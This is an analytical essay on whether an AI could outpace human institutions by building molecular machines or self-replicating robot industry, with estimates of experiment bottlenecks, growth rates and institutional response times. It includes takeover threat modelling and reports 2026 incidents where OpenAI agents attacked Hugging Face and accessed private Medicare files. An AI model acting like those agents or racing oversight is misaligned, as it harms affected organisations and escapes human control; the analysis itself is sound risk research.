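titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more information than this. It would have the scientific literature, including the laws of quantum mechanics that govern chemical bonds. The harder problem for molecular machines is what the literature lacks and calculation cannot supply. Friction between nanoscale parts may be one example.

Calculations also can't always show which of two closely matched bonds will break. For CBN's carbon-placing tool on bare silicon, the calculated strengths of the two bonds differ by only 0.03 electronvolts. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if its error is no more than about 0.04 electronvolts, so even an accurate calculation could not have shown which bond was stronger.

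Designers can sometimes avoid this problem because they need only one tool whose behaviour is easy to predict. The stronger bond in CBN's silicon-removing tool made its behaviour easier to predict. An AI could choose designs with wide margins for error and so need fewer trials. It would still need some experiments to learn which calculations to trust, particularly for moving parts that nobody has made before.

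Economists have a formula for cases where one input can partly replace another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses it for AI research, in which computing power for experiments may be the scarce input, but the same formula can describe a laboratory. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the amount of experimental work. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, the rate of research is

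*Y* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*K*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The number ρ measures how easily thinking and *K* can replace each other. When ρ is negative, research needs both, so if *K* stays at 1, even unlimited thinking cannot raise *Y* above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>.

| ρ | Greatest gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
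| 0 or above | no limit |

In these terms, Kelly expects ρ to be well below zero, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be close to zero or above it. Nobody can yet measure ρ for molecular machines, and the answer is sensitive to it. Raising ρ from −0.5 to −0.1 increases the gain from fourfold to a thousandfold.

### Automated laboratories and AI-designed proteins

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes making such disagreements more concrete by choosing a specific technology, stating assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long that AI would need to develop the technology. For a first molecular machine, the simplest assumption is that thinking takes no time. The development time is then the length of one round of building and testing multiplied by the number of rounds that must be done in sequence. The table uses illustrative figures.

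| Length of one round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | 9 hours | 2 days | 19 days |
| 3 days | 6 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 months | 6 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |

Yudkowsky's week corresponds to two rounds of three days. The six-month row might apply if each round required a new kind of instrument.

Automated laboratories have already made rounds of experiments very short for some kinds of chemistry. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes a robot that searched for better mixtures for making hydrogen from water with light. It did 688 experiments in eight days, in batches of 16, or about one batch every four and a half hours. Software used the results so far to choose what to try next. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it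 started with. The robot used ready-made ingredients and existing instruments, but the first molecular machines would need ones that do not yet exist.

More recent evidence shows how quickly AI can do the design work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), researchers asked versions of the company's AI model Claude to design small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. Claude worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with no scientific guidance after the initial instructions. Such work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

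Two outside companies then made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 proteins, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Its success rate ranged from 22% to 35% depending on the setup, while 10% to 15% is typical. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic was reporting on its own models without outside peer review.

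Laboratory testing still takes weeks, according to Anthropic. Suppose a project used to need four weeks of design and three weeks of testing. If AI cuts the design to two days, the total falls from 49 days to 23, so the project goes about twice as fast. Cutting the design time to zero would save only two more days.

Better designs can also reduce the number of rounds, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. One round was enough for 14 of the 15 targets. The other target was a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, and the tests did not confirm binding for any of the 90 designs. A machine that needed such a part would need another round, even if all its other parts worked. Binding is also much simpler than what a molecular manipulator would have to do.

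Experiments also still produce surprises. Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins that bound to TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation. The generally more capable Claude Mythos Preview failed to do so, and Anthropic's researchers do not know why.

The same report describes a test in chemical analysis where most of the delay came from waiting in a queue. The instruments take a few minutes to examine a sample, but a contract laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Anthropic calls this delay fairly standard, because the laboratory analyses molecules one at a time and other work can come in between. Claude analysed the raw data in less than 25 minutes. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour, so faster analysis saved far less time than avoiding the queue would. An automated laboratory that worked on a single project could avoid most such queues,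 so the weeks that testing takes today are a poor guide to the shortest time physically possible.

Anthropic also says that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. That is what one would expect if experiments are a bottleneck.

### Would weaker systems come first?

A long development period would warn people only if they could see what was happening. Whether they would also see weaker AI systems beforehand is a separate, long-running dispute.

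Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one that is already useful enough to transform the economy. He expected the world's output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast, since output takes more than 23 years to double at 3% annual growth. But on this view, people would have some years of experience with powerful AI before the most dangerous systems arrived, and could use the weaker systems to help them respond.

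Yudkowsky thinks sudden jumps in intelligence are more likely than not. He points out that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans built a technological civilization. An AI might cross a similar threshold before weaker systems had changed much. He says he has no precise theory of this and that a good plan must also work if no jump occurs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats how much an AI would gain from trying to improve its own intelligence as an open question.

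The philosopher David Thorstad doubts these returns would be large enough for an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that extra computing power brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. If he is right, any AI able to develop molecular machines would probably come after a long series of weaker ones.

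In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner replies to one version of the bottleneck argument. AI research is done entirely on computers, he says, so AI could automate it without robots or the laboratory work that biology needs. Amodei, who heads an AI company, forecasts in a later essay excerpted by Lockwood that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor autonomously.

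Even if Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right, an AI that became superhuman in a week would still have to run experiments before it had a molecular machine, though it would have better ideas about which ones to run.

Even if AI improves gradually, the machines could have a threshold above which their numbers grow rapidly. Suppose each machine makes an average of *R* working copies before it breaks down. If *R* is 0.9, a stock of 1,000 machines shrinks to about five after 50 generations. If *R* is 1.1, it grows to about 117,000. Engineers might improve *R* steadily for years and then see output rise sharply after one more small improvement. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden physical effect, but it also suggests that people could see machines that almost replace themselves well before any that multiply.

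Events so far fit Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. AI that can design simple binding proteins has arrived before AI that can design molecular machines, and Anthropic has published its successes and failures. Anthropic also blocks life science tasks in its most capable model because of the risk of misuse, so it has already taken a precaution in response to a partial ability. Yudkowsky could reply that the decisive threshold is still to come.

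Steady progress can also look sudden to outsiders. The playing strength of Go programs at the AI company DeepMind may have risen fairly smoothly during the mid-2010s. Most other people learned how good the programs had become when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. If developers keep their strongest AI systems or their laboratory results private, the public could miss the intermediate steps in the same way.

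## Could ordinary robots and factories outrun institutions?

Yudkowsky's argument relies on machines that nobody has built, but people could also lose the chance to intervene if larger machines multiplied fast enough. Factories already make equipment for other factories, but they cannot make workers, so beyond a certain point extra equipment would stand idle. Robots that could do every job would remove this limit, and the stock of machines could then grow as fast as existing machines could build new ones.

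Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast that might be in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They expect such growth to start after AI has automated most mental work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on how people do them. They also expect it to be slower than the growth of AI itself. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots.

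### From directed workers to nanotechnology

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise them in real time and coordinate their work. They guess that this could double output per worker, that better-run firms could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the total again. Together these make a factor of 12, which they round to ten. A LessWrong commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the gain could be much larger if the best workers are many times better than the average. Either way, the gain would be one-off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

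In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would copy itself collectively, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, though no single robot would copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Builders would keep moving to smaller machines because small things are quicker to make. In this sequence, molecular machines would arrive at the end of a long industrial expansion, while Yudkowsky imagines an AI going almost straight to them. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility, saying growth could be faster from the start if AI developed advanced nanotechnology first.

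Davidson returned to the subject with MacAskill in Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They kept the sequence but called the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". They discussed the case for weekly doublings and why self-improvement might be more plausible in physical industry than in software.

### Why the first doublings might take a year

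The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that early doublings of a fully automated stock would take about one year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. They reach this figure in two ways.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so it would take

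5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce its own value. The authors think that AI management could make this two to four times shorter, which brings it to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched an unusually good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner might expect to use it for ten years. If robots doubled every two years, each new factory would have to pay for itself in two, so that part of the cost would rise fivefold. Allowing for this, the paper puts the payback time at one to two years. It then halves that figure because human mental work might account for half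 of a robot's present cost, and AI would do that work almost for free.

Both methods use prices, so they assume that earnings can buy whatever machine is needed next. Both also rely on a guess about AI's contribution to bring the estimate down to a year. The appendix concludes with "a few years", although its calculations suggest about one.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses far more detailed data in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combines US government tables showing what each of about 400 industries buys from the others with data on the equipment each one holds. From these he calculates how fast an economy could expand if robots did all the work. A growth rate of *g* per year gives a doubling time of 0.69/*g* years. The table shows his results for factories running around the clock, with each row adding to the one above.

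| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These figures describe an economy already arranged for growth, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of the series, Binder models the shift between the two and finds that electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand. It would take about four years to double once robots could do all the work, and roughly two more to double again. Four years is therefore a better estimate than one year for the first doubling of all industry, although the number of robots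 could rise from almost none to tens of millions in that time.

None of this establishes whether full automation will happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### How growth could speed up

Goods usually get cheaper as industries make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole and between two and ten for energy technologies. Computer chips are an extreme case, at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves.

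Suppose that doublings take a year at first, and that the doubling time halves after every *k* doublings. Adding up the successive doublings shows that the doubling time falls to *r* years after

(1 − *r*) / (1 − 2<sup>−1/*k*</sup>) years.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (*k*) | Time until doublings take a month | Time until they take a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
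| 5 | 7.1 years | 7.6 years |

Most of the time passes while growth is still fairly slow. In the middle row, the doubling time takes more than four years to fall to a month, then less than four more months to fall to a week.

Learning cannot continue like this indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10<sup>14</sup> humanoid robots, about a billion times the number made so far. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or, with the fastest learning, less than a second. The last figure is absurd for a robot the size of a person, so such a long extrapolation proves little.

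They suggest doubling in days or weeks as a more reasonable upper speed, based on animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. One LessWrong commenter objects that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, so animals show what is achievable without setting a limit. That is correct, but a fly gets many of its complex molecules ready-made in its food, while a robot industry would also have to run the mines, smelters and chip plants.

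The time it takes to build a factory sets another limit. In the third part of his series, Binder gives a simple model in which new equipment starts work only after a delay *τ*. If the economy would grow at rate *a* without the delay, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>.

If machinery could double in 25 days without delays, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about 95 days. Making the machinery ten times as productive, with the same delay, would shorten that only to about 44 days. Robots working around the clock could speed up construction, but concrete would still need time to harden and new chip plants to reduce defects. Binder estimates that methods already in use, or used in the past, could support doublings every four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and some from reviving old methods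 that used more workers and less machinery.

An engineer who commented on that part arrived at a figure of five weeks by assuming everything was five times smaller. Most industrial processes would then run about five times as fast, for the same geometric reason that favours molecular manipulators. He noted that ovens and electric motors would not. The miniature factories would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. So some of the benefit of small size might be available long before anyone could place atoms.

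Engineered organisms could also come before nanotechnology, since cells already copy themselves. One gram of insects that doubled every two days would weigh a billion tonnes after 100 days, as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots. But they would be hard to feed. During the last two days they would gain a quarter of a billion tonnes a day and, if they turned a tenth of their food into body mass, would eat 2.5 billion tonnes a day. By Freitas's figures, all living things together produce only about 1.4 billion tonnes of new matter a day. Designing insects that could grow into useful machines would also require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

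### Why one missing part matters

All these estimates assume high closure. If a robot industry makes a share *c* of its parts by weight and buys the rest from a supplier who delivers *m* tonnes a day, it can build at most

*m* / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of machines a day. At 99% closure, ten tonnes of bought parts support 1,000 tonnes of machines. That is a great deal of output, but it cannot rise further until the supplier delivers more, however fast the industry's own factories work. Raising closure to 99.9% lifts the ceiling tenfold, which is enough for only about three more doublings.

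Humanoid robots have a bottleneck of this kind in their joints, which need reducers, precise gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that the world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and that a typical humanoid needs six. Even with every one of those reducers, robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about 30 times the output of 2025, or five doublings. Cameras and batteries would not run short until much later. Reducer makers could expand, since they do not need the clean rooms that chipmakers do, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

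A shortage of human labour can also limit production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI developers to have automated the last tasks by then. His argument is weaker if few people can learn the remaining task, such as assembling the optics of a chipmaking machine.

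Chips were the main point of dispute in the LessWrong comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One commenter thought they could be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for slow construction by expanding the chip industry more. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that his data might obscure the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger sector. The commenter's concern seems reasonable, because a shortage of a part that accounts for 1% of a robot's cost can still delay production of the whole robot.

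### One project or a whole economy?

Robin Hanson had raised the question of closure in a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself largely in isolation and go from obscurity to power over the world. Hanson thought this ignored how much each part of a modern economy depends on the rest.

He quoted his own 1999 essay, in which he argued that futurists expect an unrealistic degree of self-sufficiency. Tribes once made nearly everything they used, but people have since grown richer by specialising and trading. Drexler's small, independent factories would go against that trend. They would need to control atoms and also automate everything inside one device, including quality control, waste disposal and recovery from errors.

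Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool that claimed to have found a set of tools that improved one another. It would keep them to itself until they were good enough to take over the world economy. He argued that investors should be doubtful because most tools improve with the help of ideas and products from elsewhere. He compared UberTool to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse, but other people did most of the later development.

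Hanson extrapolated from the earlier shifts to farming and industry, and thought the entire world economy might one day double every month or so. But he objected to the idea that one project would grow that fast while everyone else stood still.

A project with a millionth of the world's output needs about 20 more doublings than the rest of the world to match it. If the project's output doubles every year while the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, that takes about 21 years. If it doubles every week, that takes about 20 weeks. If the project sells its robots and this makes the rest of the world grow at the same rate, it never catches up.

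Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to do for itself much of what companies now get from trade. Molecular machines would make that easier because they could build many products from a few simple materials. Without such machines, Hanson's case is much stronger. Binder's automated economy needs nothing from outside only because it includes every US industry and he treats the country as if it did not trade. A whole country might therefore outgrow its rivals with ordinary robots, but a single secret project would find that very difficult.

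### How fast companies build robots and factories now

Denain and Rivière estimate current robot production as follows. The doubling times are for annual output and follow the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
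| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots is already doubling faster than Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do more of the world's factory work, is growing far more slowly.

Sudden wartime demand can greatly speed up production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took the United States four years, even with wartime urgency and government money. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate assumes that people would still run the factories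 and excludes robots building robots.

Building new factories would take much of the first year. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months.

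Chip plants take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

Getting power can take even longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Much of that time was spent on studies and queues, which a builder can sometimes avoid. In 2024, xAI built a data centre in Memphis in about four months and ran it partly on gas turbines next to the site.

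Most of the supporting industries grow too slowly today to double in a year, though the best factory projects show that some of them could. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that any technology spreads so fast. He says it takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to deploy one widely enough to reshape the world economy. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. History supports Brooks, but in his examples people had to learn to use each new technology, and robots run by a capable AI might require much less human learning.

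### What outsiders would see

People could hardly miss the first stage, since millions would be taking instructions from AI at work. But they might not see it as the start of a larger change, because employers have often introduced new ways to direct and monitor staff.

Robot factories would be the hardest stage to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about ten square kilometres of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 construction workers. The factories would also need mines and power stations. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour early on, so the build-up would be visible in prices before most of the robots existed.

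Small drones are an exception. Ukrainian makers started in artisan workshops and later produced more than two million drones a year, so a country could spread production across thousands of ordinary buildings.

People who saw a build-up might not want to stop it. Most of it would look like an economic boom, and Binder argues that any state that banned the robots would soon fall behind those that allowed them.

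Molecular machines would be easy to miss at first, because a small stock of them would fit on a laboratory bench and need little power. If they came after years of robot-led growth, governments might already be watching for them, but would have to pick out one unusual laboratory among many new factories. If an AI developed them first, as Yudkowsky imagines, governments might see no industrial build-up until the machines needed large amounts of power and raw materials.

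## How long do human institutions take to respond?

Even if a government noticed unusual machines at once, it would still have to find out who was behind them, choose a response and carry it out. Yudkowsky's fifth premise is that this takes institutions days to years, but he offered little evidence about how institutions behave. Several recent events have left dated records from which response times can be worked out. A response has four parts:

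- **Detection:** noticing that something has happened.
- **Attribution:** finding out what caused it or who is responsible.
- **Decision:** choosing what to do and getting any necessary permission.
- **Execution:** doing it.

If each part has to wait for the one before it, the response time is

*T* = *t*<sub>detection</sub> + *t*<sub>attribution</sub> + *t*<sub>decision</sub> + *t*<sub>execution</sub>.

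The parts often overlap, and people can sometimes skip one. They may act before they know the cause, or decide in advance what they would do. The harm from a delay depends on how many times the problem doubles while people are responding.

### The 2010 stock-market crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, described the swing in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). The Dow Jones index of large companies lost 573 points, or about 5.5%, in five minutes, then regained 543 of them in the next minute and a half.

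Share prices closely followed the price of E-mini futures, contracts that track an index of 500 large companies and trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many traders had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Each of these sales can lower the price enough to trigger the next. According to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (Gensler, 2010), the exchange's computers checked for such a cascade and paused trading for five seconds if waiting stop-loss orders were about to move the E-mini price by more than six points.

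The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., just after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owns the exchange. During the pause, traders could cancel orders or place most kinds of new ones, but the computers matched no buyers with sellers. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The regulators' final report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), found that selling pressure had eased during the pause and more buyers had come forward.

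No official could have done this in time. The exchange had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand, so nobody had to decide anything that afternoon or know why prices were falling. Duffy had an interest in praising his own system, and he also says buyers had started to return just before the pause. But the stock market had no such system, and some individual shares there kept falling for minutes.

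The stock market's other automatic defences worked less well. A rule dating from the 1987 crash would have halted all trading, but at that time of day it required a fall of 20%, and the Dow had fallen only about 9%. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in individual shares that were falling fast, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges, which had not slowed down. Duffy thinks this made some falls worse, while Schapiro says opinions differed.

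People also acted quickly where existing rules allowed them to. As the markets closed that day, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, which affected 286 securities. New rules took longer. Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges four days after the crash, and the exchanges then proposed pausing trading in individual shares. The SEC (2010) asked the public to comment on the proposal before deciding. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, it approved a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The exchanges could begin using the pause the next day.

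Working out the cause took much longer. The SEC had to examine more than 17 million trades from a single hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their final report on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010), 147 days after the crash.

Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of helping to create the conditions for it. The CFTC alleged that he had placed very large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make prices fall. It also alleged that he had used a program to do this on more than 400 trading days, continuing until the month of his arrest. The CFTC (2016) later reported that he had admitted the allegations in a proposed settlement. CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange, responded to the charges that it and the regulators had found that the futures market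 did not cause the crash.

The SEC introduced the trading pause for individual shares without waiting to find out what had started the fall, because it could see that a pause would help whatever the cause. But the long search for the cause delayed stopping Sarao, who had years to continue.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

News of COVID-19 travelled quickly at first. On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia. The next day, a Chinese business publication reported on one of them, and software that scans the news for signs of disease picked up the story. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about the outbreak by three separate routes that day, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review of the international response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Nobody knows how long the virus had been spreading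 by then, so detection may have come weeks or more after the first infection.

Scientists in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January. A complete sequence from a laboratory in Shanghai became public on 11 January. WHO set up an emergency team on 1 January, one day after the first report, and published guidance for countries between 10 and 12 January (WHO 2020).

It took longer to establish that the virus spread between people. On 14 January WHO repeated a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of this, but told reporters the same day that limited spread was possible. Chinese experts confirmed it on 20 January, and the authorities locked down Wuhan three days later. The panel thinks health authorities should assume that any new respiratory virus of this kind spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. That assumption would have let governments take precautions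 almost three weeks earlier.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly. One difficulty was that it had no level of warning to recommend between an emergency and no emergency. It met again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency that day, 30 days after the first report. The panel thinks the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting, which would make the avoidable delay eight days.

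Governments then took even longer to act. Many waited until after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports that the panel called February "a lost month" and acknowledged that even the declaration had prompted little preparation.

The later delay mattered much more, by a rough calculation. WHO counted 98 cases outside China on 30 January and 176 on 4 February, so cases were doubling about every six days. At that rate, they would multiply by about 2.5 in eight days and by about 120 in the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March. The figures are uncertain because countries were mainly testing people who had travelled from Wuhan, but they suggest that a faster declaration would have helped little unless governments had also acted faster.

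A Covid-19 vaccine took most of 2020. Moderna, an American company, injected its first trial volunteer on 16 March, 65 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, after a large trial, and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, 343 days after the first report of the outbreak. China and Russia had authorised vaccines earlier, before completing such trials. The previous fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, had taken about four years.

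### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. No emergency had prompted it, so it is an example of lawmaking at an ordinary pace. The proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT, the most famous product built on such a model, came out 19 months later, and lawmakers added rules for these models during negotiations.

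EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. That was five years and three months after the Commission proposed the Act, and three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

The last two years of this were a planned transition, which gave companies time to comply and regulators time to prepare. A government in a hurry could shorten it. But the first agreement took more than two and a half years, compared with the SEC's 35 days for its new trading pause. Existing laws let the American exchanges and the SEC change trading rules, while the EU had to create both the rules and the power to enforce them, and 27 governments and a parliament took part in the decision.

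### Two AI incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

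OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day but did not yet realise its own agents were to blame. Willison (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026) dates that discovery to 20 July, when the two companies were in contact again and found they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made a public statement the next day. Its technical report appeared on 26 August with an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

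It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to find out whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing this, but OpenAI had to know before it could deal with the source. Until 20 July, each company had only part of the evidence.

The other incident came to light more slowly. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates alone do not show how much of the delay was in noticing the access and how much in reporting it.

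The dates of the two incidents show that a company can take more than a week to recognise the actions of its own AI. They don't measure how fast an AI could make machines, because the agents acted on computers and built nothing.

### The response times compared

The table gives the time from the start of each case to the end of each part of the response. A dash means that the part does not apply or that its time cannot be calculated from the dates above.

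| Case and starting point | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures pause, from the half-second price fall | about a second | not needed | made beforehand | about a second |
| Pause for individual shares, from the crash | minutes | 147 days (final report); almost 5 years (charges) | 35 days | 36 days |
| COVID-19 emergency, from the first report to WHO | same day | 9 days (new coronavirus); 20 days (spread between people) | 30 days | 71 days or more in many countries |
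| COVID-19 vaccine, from the same report | same day | 11 days (public genetic sequence) | 337 days (British authorisation) | 343 days (first British dose) |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, from the first proposal | — | — | 39 months (law in force) | 63 months (enforcement) |
| Hugging Face attack, from 11 July | within about 2 days | 9 days | within about 2 days | about 2 days |
| Medicare files, from 18 June | 84 days (Australian government) | — | — | — |

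These few well-documented cases are not a representative sample. They probably make detection look faster than it usually is, because they can't include events that nobody ever noticed.

Whether these response times are too long depends on how fast the machines multiply. If a stock of robots doubled every year, as in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, it would grow by only about 6% during a 30-day response. If it doubled every week, it would grow almost 20-fold. Over the 63 months that the EU needed, even a stock that doubled every year would grow nearly 40-fold.

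Molecular machines could in theory be far faster than human institutions. With enough supplies, Drexler's replicators would multiply a millionfold in five and a half hours. Under the international health rules that applied in 2020, a government had 48 hours to assess an urgent report of disease and another 24 to tell WHO, so the replicators could multiply that much before even the first deadline passed.

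### Where the time goes

Some of these delays are physical. A vaccine trial has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for enough of the volunteers to be exposed to the virus. Factories have to make the doses, and lorries have to deliver them. People can save time by doing several steps at once, as drug companies did when they started mass production before their trials had finished. Skipping a step also saves time, but it risks using something that does not work. China and Russia took this risk when they gave people vaccines before the large trials were complete.

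Many more of the delays come from deliberation and law. The SEC asked for public comment. WHO had to verify reports and consult a committee. On 28 January 2020, its director-general agreed with China's president to send an international team of experts, but WHO did not receive final permission until 9 February. The team began work a week later, and travel took up very little of the 19 days since the agreement.

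Such procedures usually have a purpose. Public comment can reveal mistakes in a rule, and checking a report can prevent a false alarm. But the panel concluded that the international health rules hindered fast action more than they helped it. It noted that data moves online almost instantly while officials handle information slowly, and that viruses spread at the faster pace.

Other delays happen because nobody is looking for the problem. Governments had received years of warnings about a pandemic and had not acted on them, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. When they tested mainly travellers from Wuhan, they could easily miss people who had caught the virus locally. The regulators who took five years to charge Sarao had records of his trading all along.

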